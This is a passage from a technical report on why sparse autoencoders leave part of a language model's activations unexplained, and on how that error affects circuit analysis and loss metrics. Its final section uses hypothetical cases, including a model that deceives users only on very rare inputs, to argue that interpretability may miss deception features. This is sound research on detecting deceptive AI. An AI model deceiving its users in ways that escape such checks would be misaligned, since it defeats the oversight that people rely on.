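| Always the first signal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The stronger signal on each token | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The second option has less total error, so training favors it. Most of its error is nonlinear because a linear map cannot identify which signal the dictionary left out. Adding latents would reduce this error quickly in two dimensions, as it does for the circle, but much more slowly with dozens of dense signals.

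The theory of Peng and colleagues implies that sparse features cause the same problem when more of them are present than L0 allows. This shortage of active latents fits the data well. Raising L0 removes it but enlarging the dictionary doesn't, and a stronger encoder with the same number of active latents would help little, as Engels and colleagues found.

Sun and colleagues studied the signals that dictionaries had already captured, not the reconstruction error. Their results show that dense signals exist but not how much of the error comes from them.

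### Features encoded by magnitude

A network could use the length along a direction to store separate pieces of information, not just a feature's strength. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found an example, the "onion-like" features mentioned earlier, in recurrent networks trained on artificial sequence tasks.

An artificial example shows how a dictionary could fail on such a code. A network stores a sequence of three items by adding their directions with strengths 1, ½ and ¼. All positions use the same large set of perpendicular directions, so only an item's strength indicates its position. A dictionary with two active latents will drop the third item, which accounts for 1/16 ÷ (1 + 1/4 + 1/16), or about 5%, of the variance. A linear map can predict only about 5% of this error, because it cannot separate a weak item from a strong one along the same direction.

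Allowing a third latent to be active would remove the error. Adding latents to the dictionary would help only if the new ones represented combinations of items, and 1,000 items form a million ordered pairs. The code therefore predicts roughly the observed pattern. Even a perfect reconstruction would be hard to interpret, because the same latent would mean different things at different activation strengths.

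The evidence for magnitude codes, in which different strengths of one direction carry different meanings, comes from artificial tasks, and one result for language models counts against their being widespread. Engels and colleagues could predict the squared length of an activation almost perfectly with a linear formula. If a direction had strengths of 0, 1 and 2 for three different meanings, it would add 0, 1 and 4 to the squared length, and no linear formula turns those strengths into those values. The test would miss magnitude codes that contribute little to the total length.

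### Interactions between features

Two features might together add something that neither adds alone. Suppose an activation is

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₁z₂d₃

and the dictionary has latents only for d₁ and d₂. If d₃ is perpendicular to the other directions, the error is z₁z₂d₃. The product z₁z₂ is not a linear function of z₁ and z₂, but a linear map can still read it from the activation, because it has its own direction. The interaction then counts as linear error, and a larger dictionary could learn d₃ as another latent. It would contribute to nonlinear error only if d₃ overlapped with the directions of other features.

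In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for interactions in the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. He trained a dictionary with 50,000 latents, then a second model that predicted the reconstruction error from the latents' strengths, using a linear part and a part based on products of pairs of strengths. The two parts together reduced the error by 23.4%, with 95.5% of the correction coming from the linear part and 4.5% from the products.

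Adding a linear function of the strengths to a reconstruction is equivalent to changing the dictionary's directions and offset. The linear part is therefore not evidence for interactions, and much of the gain may show only that the original dictionary was not fully trained. When Claflin trained all the parts together, the error was 41.3% lower than the ordinary dictionary's, but this version also had more parameters. The study covers one layer of one model and used only 5 million tokens. The small contribution from products suggests that pairwise interactions are at most a minor source of error in that layer, although Claflin's method may have been too limited to find more complex interactions.

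### Noise

A language model normally computes the same activation each time it processes the same text, so the unstructured noise that Gao and colleagues proposed as an extreme explanation is not random.

If such noise spreads evenly over 4,000 dimensions, the best match among 16,000 random directions would remove about 0.4% of its squared length, and the best among a million about 0.6%. Thirty active latents chosen from 16,000 would remove about 8%. An error made of such noise would therefore barely change as the dictionary gains latents and would fall a little as L0 rises.

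Noise alone fits the other measurements less well. Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the nonlinear error. It explained 41% of that error's variance, and its latents were only slightly less interpretable than those trained on linear error. Subtracting the linear prediction mixes some signal into the nonlinear error, as in the earlier noise example, but this could account for the full 41% only if the original dictionary had left about 41% of the activation variance unexplained.

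Testing dictionaries with a much higher L0 would help distinguish noise from error caused by too few active latents. If each token involves 200 dimensions of real structure, the nonlinear error should fall steeply until L0 reaches about 200 and then level off. If the error is noise spread over thousands of dimensions, it would fall only gradually as L0 rises.

### Dictionaries built for blocks and dense signals

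If multidimensional features cause much of the error, a dictionary designed for them might reconstruct activations better. Several designs from 2026 group latents into blocks and select a few blocks for each activation. All the latents in a selected block can be active, so one block could represent the whole weekday circle.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared their version, SASA, with ordinary dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. All had 24,576 directions and an L0 of 120, which in SASA meant 20 active blocks of six latents each.

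| Dictionary | Loss recovered | Accuracy at identifying members of a category |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 68.9% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 86.2% |

The second score measures, for example, how well a classifier using at most six directions can tell which weekday a text mentions from the latents that best detect weekdays in general. SASA organized this information better but lost about four times as much of the model's predictive performance. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge this drawback in reconstruction.

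Comparing methods at equal L0 puts block designs at a disadvantage, because an ordinary dictionary can combine any latents while a block design must activate them in fixed groups. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which introduced another block design called the block-sparse featurizer, raises this objection. It instead compares how many bits each method needs to describe the activations of the vision model DINOv3 at the same error. Blocks of two to four dimensions needed fewer bits than single latents at every dictionary size and sparsity tested.

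Blocks save bits because specifying one of 4,096 blocks of four latents takes 12 bits, while specifying which four of 16,384 latents are active takes about 51. This saving is evidence that the features of DINOv3 come in groups, but not that block designs leave less error at equal L0. The model of activations behind the design also includes an error term. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes each activation as a sum of positions within a few blocks, plus a remainder ε.

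Designs with a dense component have a similar problem. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested one called TFA, which adds a dense predicted code to a sparse one. When the researchers kept only the largest few activations on each token, TFA lost much of its reconstruction quality. They had not retrained it under this limit, so the test may exaggerate the loss. The result still suggests that TFA needs many active entries to reconstruct well, as we would expect if dense signals need more active latents than a sparse dictionary allows.

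## How much the unexplained variance matters to the model's output

The effect of a dictionary's reconstruction error on the model's output depends on the error's direction as well as its size, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A small error can therefore change the model's answer when a larger one would not.

### Variance and function

Suppose a model is choosing between the tokens "has" and "have". At one layer, its activation consists of two independent signals along perpendicular directions: s, which is either 10 or −10, and t, which is either 1 or −1. Later layers don't use s, and the logit they give "have" minus the logit they give "has" is 4t.

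| What the dictionary reproduces | Variance unexplained | Probability of the token the model originally preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 0% | 98% |
| Only s | 1% | 50% |
| Only t | 99% | 98% |

The variance is 10² + 1² = 101, of which t contributes 1. A dictionary that drops t explains 99% of the variance, but it reduces the model's output to chance. Dropping s instead leaves the output unchanged, even though the dictionary then explains only 1% of the variance.

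Real dictionaries also differ in how much an error of a given size harms the model's predictions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports that end-to-end dictionaries, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, generally have large reconstruction errors but little effect on the predictions. Gao and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries raised GPT-2's prediction loss less than other types with the same squared error.

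Among TopK dictionaries that differed only in size, the squared error and the rise in loss fell together along a smooth curve, so unexplained variance is a reasonable guide for comparing such dictionaries. Engels and colleagues' finding that linear and nonlinear error both raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size also supports this use. But these results are averages over many tokens, and a particular answer can depend on a part of the error that hardly affects the average.

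The harm to the model's output may not grow steadily with the size of the error. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated real activations in random directions and found that the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance had no such plateau. One possible explanation is that a network with overlapping features has to suppress small amounts of interference, although Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, warned that there could be more trivial explanations. If the plateau is real, reducing an error helps only if the error was large enough to move the activation off the plateau.

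### What loss recovered leaves out

Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's output more directly, but its usual baseline replaces the residual stream with zeros. This erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, making its predictions so bad that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Suppose a model's loss is 1.8, and it rises to 13.8 when the activations are replaced with zeros and to 2.02 when they are replaced with the dictionary's reconstructions. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.22/12, or 98.2%. A much worse dictionary that raised the loss to 3.0 would still score 90%.

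Gao and colleagues reported 98.2% for their largest GPT-4 autoencoder, but they preferred to express the loss as an equivalent amount of training computing power (compute). A language model's loss falls predictably as developers use more compute to train it, so we can estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as GPT-4 has when it uses the autoencoder's reconstructions. With the 16-million-latent autoencoder, this was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

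The two scores are compatible. If the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a tenth of the compute multiplies the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12. In the example, this raises the loss from 1.8 to 2.02, the same rise that gave the score of 98.2%.

Loss falls so slowly with compute that even a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute, so the 10% figure does not mean that the autoencoder lost 90% of what GPT-4 knows. The measure also requires several models from one family, trained with different amounts of compute, which outside researchers often don't have. Two models with the same loss can have different abilities, so GPT-4 with reconstructed activations may not behave like a smaller GPT-4.

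Neither score detects a change in predictions that leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss is ln 2 in both cases, although the model's second choice has changed. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does detect the change. It multiplies each original probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the new one and sums the results, which gives 0.42 here and 0 for identical predictions. The difference matters in practice. When Ognev and colleagues rebuilt one model's activations from another's latents, loss recovered fell only slightly but KL divergence roughly doubled.

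Some of the added loss may arise because the later layers were not trained on reconstructions. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, froze the autoencoder and fine-tuned the language model around it to match the original predictions, which removed 30% to 55% of the added loss. Some of this improvement may have come from the fine-tuned layers compensating for information missing from the reconstructions, as well as from adapting to them.

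### Whether reconstruction errors are unusually harmful

In 2024, Wes Gurnee, who led the study of universal neurons, found what seemed to be a flaw in sparse autoencoders. He replaced GPT-2's activations with their reconstructions and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. He then repeated the test, replacing each activation with a random point as far from it as its reconstruction was. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For the outputs of attention blocks, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

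Shrinkage did not explain the gap. The accumulation of errors over many tokens did not explain it either, because the reconstruction usually did more than twice the damage even when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position. He concluded that autoencoders make systematic errors, and that making those errors smaller might not make reconstructions more faithful.

The result depends on what counts as a random change. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions but vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose that later layers read only 10 of the dimensions, and that activations and reconstruction errors both lie within 100 dimensions that include those 10. An error spread evenly over the 100 dimensions has 10% of its squared length in the 10 that later layers read. A random change spread evenly over all 768 has only 10/768, or 1.3%, of its squared length there. The reconstruction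 error would then appear about eight times as harmful, even though its direction within the 100 dimensions was random.

Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to moving an activation in a direction drawn evenly from the whole space than in a direction based on random activations with a realistic mean and covariance. Lee and Heimersheim later tested reconstruction errors, which the earlier work had not done, and found a flaw in the earlier comparison. Heimersheim and Mendel had moved each activation x toward another activation y, along y − x, which removes part of x and so does extra damage.

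Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two activations unrelated to x, either real activations or artificial ones with a realistic covariance. They first reproduced Gurnee's gap with the original baseline. With the new baselines, the random changes generally had an effect much closer to that of the reconstruction. In layer 6, the two effects were nearly the same for dictionaries with a wide range of L0 values. They differed more in some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not determine why.

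This is good evidence that reconstruction errors are not unusually harmful for their size, at least in GPT-2, but it does not show that they are harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features. The new baseline therefore suggests that a reconstruction error does about as much damage as an equally large change in the model's own features. We would expect this if the error contained features the model uses.

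In a related experiment, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from dictionary latents (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*). Copying the statistics and geometry of real combinations of latents made the artificial activations more realistic, but they still lacked the plateaus found around real activations. This suggests that latents miss something about real activations, which could be in the reconstruction error or in how the model combines the latents.

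### Error nodes in circuits

Average measures do not show whether the error affects a particular answer. Researchers who trace the steps behind an answer have to account for the error explicitly, because otherwise their description would be of a different, less accurate model. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used method, treats the error as one more part of each activation:

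x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + ε

Including the error, ε, makes the equation exact for any dictionary. The model can then be represented as a graph whose nodes are latents and errors at particular token positions. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies this method to a classifier of short biographies and draws latents as rectangles and influential errors as triangles.

The four-latent dictionary from the start of the report shows how much a small error can matter in such a graph. It rebuilt the activation (2, 1, 1) from two latents, with an error of (0, 0.16, −0.12). Suppose that a later component computes 3 times the second entry minus 4 times the third:

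| Part of the activation | Squared length | Contribution to the later component |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 1.96 | −1.96 |
| Error | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Whole activation | 6.00 | −1.00 |

The error accounts for less than 1% of the squared length but cancels about half of latent 2's contribution. A graph without the error node would show the component receiving nearly twice its true input.

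#### How researchers measure a node's influence

A real model is not linear, so researchers measure influence by changing one node at a time. They might give the model "The teacher" and "The teachers" and record each node's value for both. They then run the model on the first text, set one node to its value from the second, and measure how much the logit of "have" rises relative to that of "has". Testing every node this way would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients and keep only the nodes whose estimated effect is above a threshold.

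To check the resulting circuit, they replace every node outside it with its average value and compute

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) ÷ (full model − empty)

Each term is a difference in logits, and "empty" means that every node is set to its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference.

Average faithfulness can be misleading when it includes prompts on which the model has low confidence. If the logit difference is 0.5 for the full model, 0.4 for the empty circuit and 1.4 for the circuit under test, faithfulness is (1.4 − 0.4) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4) = 10. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp research project, found many such outliers in a circuit of about 1,000 nodes in Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers kept only the prompts on which the model had high confidence, average faithfulness fell from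 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

#### How much passes through the errors

The same project studied sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the model must choose a plural verb to match "girls". The researchers replaced the residual stream's errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, so nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb depended on these errors. Errors in the residual stream mattered much more than those in MLP and attention outputs, as Marks and colleagues had also found.

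The errors mattered most in layers 14 to 17. To find out where the errors' information went, the researchers held the errors at their averages and restored some later latents to their normal values. Restoring the most important one, a layer 18 latent for plural subjects, had no effect. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.8 and 0.9, and as few as three were enough when the range was widened to layers 16 to 21.

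This suggests that the errors contain intermediate results that later dictionaries represent as ordinary latents. The researchers propose that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, and that a single-layer dictionary cannot represent the unfinished versions. However, the restored latents had values from a normal run, in which all the errors were present, so the experiment shows where the information ends up but not how the model computed it. Missing features in the earlier dictionaries could also produce the same result.

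Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses a different kind of dictionary, which predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs instead of reconstructing one activation. This dictionary still needs error nodes to match the original model exactly. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, these nodes often have a substantial influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

In either kind of graph, an influential error node means that something researchers have not identified affected the answer. Following the path backward may not reveal what it was. In the Gemma circuit, the early errors were connected mostly to one another, so a path could pass through several layers without reaching an interpretable latent.

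#### When the error hides a latent's influence

The error can also make a latent seem less important than the feature it represents. Researchers usually test a latent by subtracting its contribution from the activation and leaving the rest, including the error, in place. If a dictionary sets a latent's strength 30% too low, subtracting the latent leaves 30% of the feature behind.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran this kind of test on latents that respond to a single word. Removing such a latent significantly lowered that word's logit in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer and one set of dictionaries. To measure how completely the removal worked, Cho and colleagues also converted the altered activation directly into word scores and checked whether the word's rank stayed within about twice its original value. It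 did for 96% to 98% of latents with Llama Scope dictionaries, and for 62% to 71% with Gemma Scope dictionaries on the two Gemma 2 models.

Those dictionaries belong to different language models, so the gap could come from differences between the models. But the figure also varied within a single model, Gemma 3 1B, where it was 91% with Gemma Scope and 68% with BatchTopK dictionaries. Immediately after the removal, the activation contains only the other latents, the constant offset and the error, so much of what preserves the word's rank must be in those three components. Cho and colleagues attribute the high figures to redundancy among latents, but they did not separate the other latents' contribution from the error's.

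### What follows for claims about safety

Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a list of all of a model's features could help establish that the model will never deliberately deceive anyone. The unexplained variance makes this much harder, but it matters less for the more modest goal of detecting a feature researchers already know about.

#### Detecting a known feature

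A detector for lying needs only one latent, or a small group of them, that is active when the model lies, so the dictionary does not have to be complete. Anthropic distinguishes two ways a latent can fall short. Its specificity is the chance that the concept is present when the latent is active, and its sensitivity is the chance that the latent is active when the concept is present. Specificity is easier to measure because researchers can read the texts that activate the latent. To measure sensitivity, they have to find examples of the concept without relying on the latent. When Anthropic had Claude search 160,000 short texts, Claude found too few about the Golden Gate Bridge to test the sensitivity of the latent for it.

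If researchers have examples of lying, they can also train a classifier on the full activations. Unlike a detector based on latents, this classifier can use information in the reconstruction error. Engels compared classifiers trained on latents with classifiers trained on activations, testing how well they generalized and how much data they needed, and reported negative results for the latents.

Researchers can also change a model's behavior with an incomplete dictionary. Marks and colleagues improved a classifier by removing latents that people judged irrelevant to its task, and this worked significantly better than removing neurons. In all these cases, researchers can measure success on examples, but the results may not carry over to kinds of lying that the examples leave out.

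#### Ruling out an unknown feature

The claim that a model will never lie covers every input, including untested ones. Suppose a model deceives its users only when a certain feature is present, which happens on one token in ten million, and the dictionary lacks this feature. If omitting it raises the loss by 5 on those tokens, the average loss rises by 0.0000005, which is too little for any realistic measurement of loss recovered to detect.

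Chris Olah described rare features as less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable when the goal is to explain most of a model's behavior, but a claim that the model never does something is false if it does it even once. If, as he warned, some features are too rare for dictionaries to capture, failing to find a latent for deception is only weak evidence that the model has no deception feature.

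Researchers can test directly whether the error at a layer affects a model's answers by replacing that layer's activations with their reconstructions. If the answers stay the same, they do not depend on the error at that layer. Researchers can run this test on any set of inputs, but the result applies only to those inputs.

A more drastic solution would be to deploy the model with the reconstructions permanently in place. If they replaced the residual stream at every position in one layer, later layers would receive only a combination of known latents. For GPT-4, this would have raised the loss to a level typical of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Fine-tuning the surrounding layers might reverse part of this increase, but it could also change what the latents mean, so researchers would have to interpret them again.

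Even a dictionary with no error would not be enough to rule out deception. One latent might represent what is true and another what the user hopes to hear, and neither is a sign of deception by itself. Later layers could combine them to produce a pleasing falsehood, so researchers would also have to show that the model never uses them in this way.
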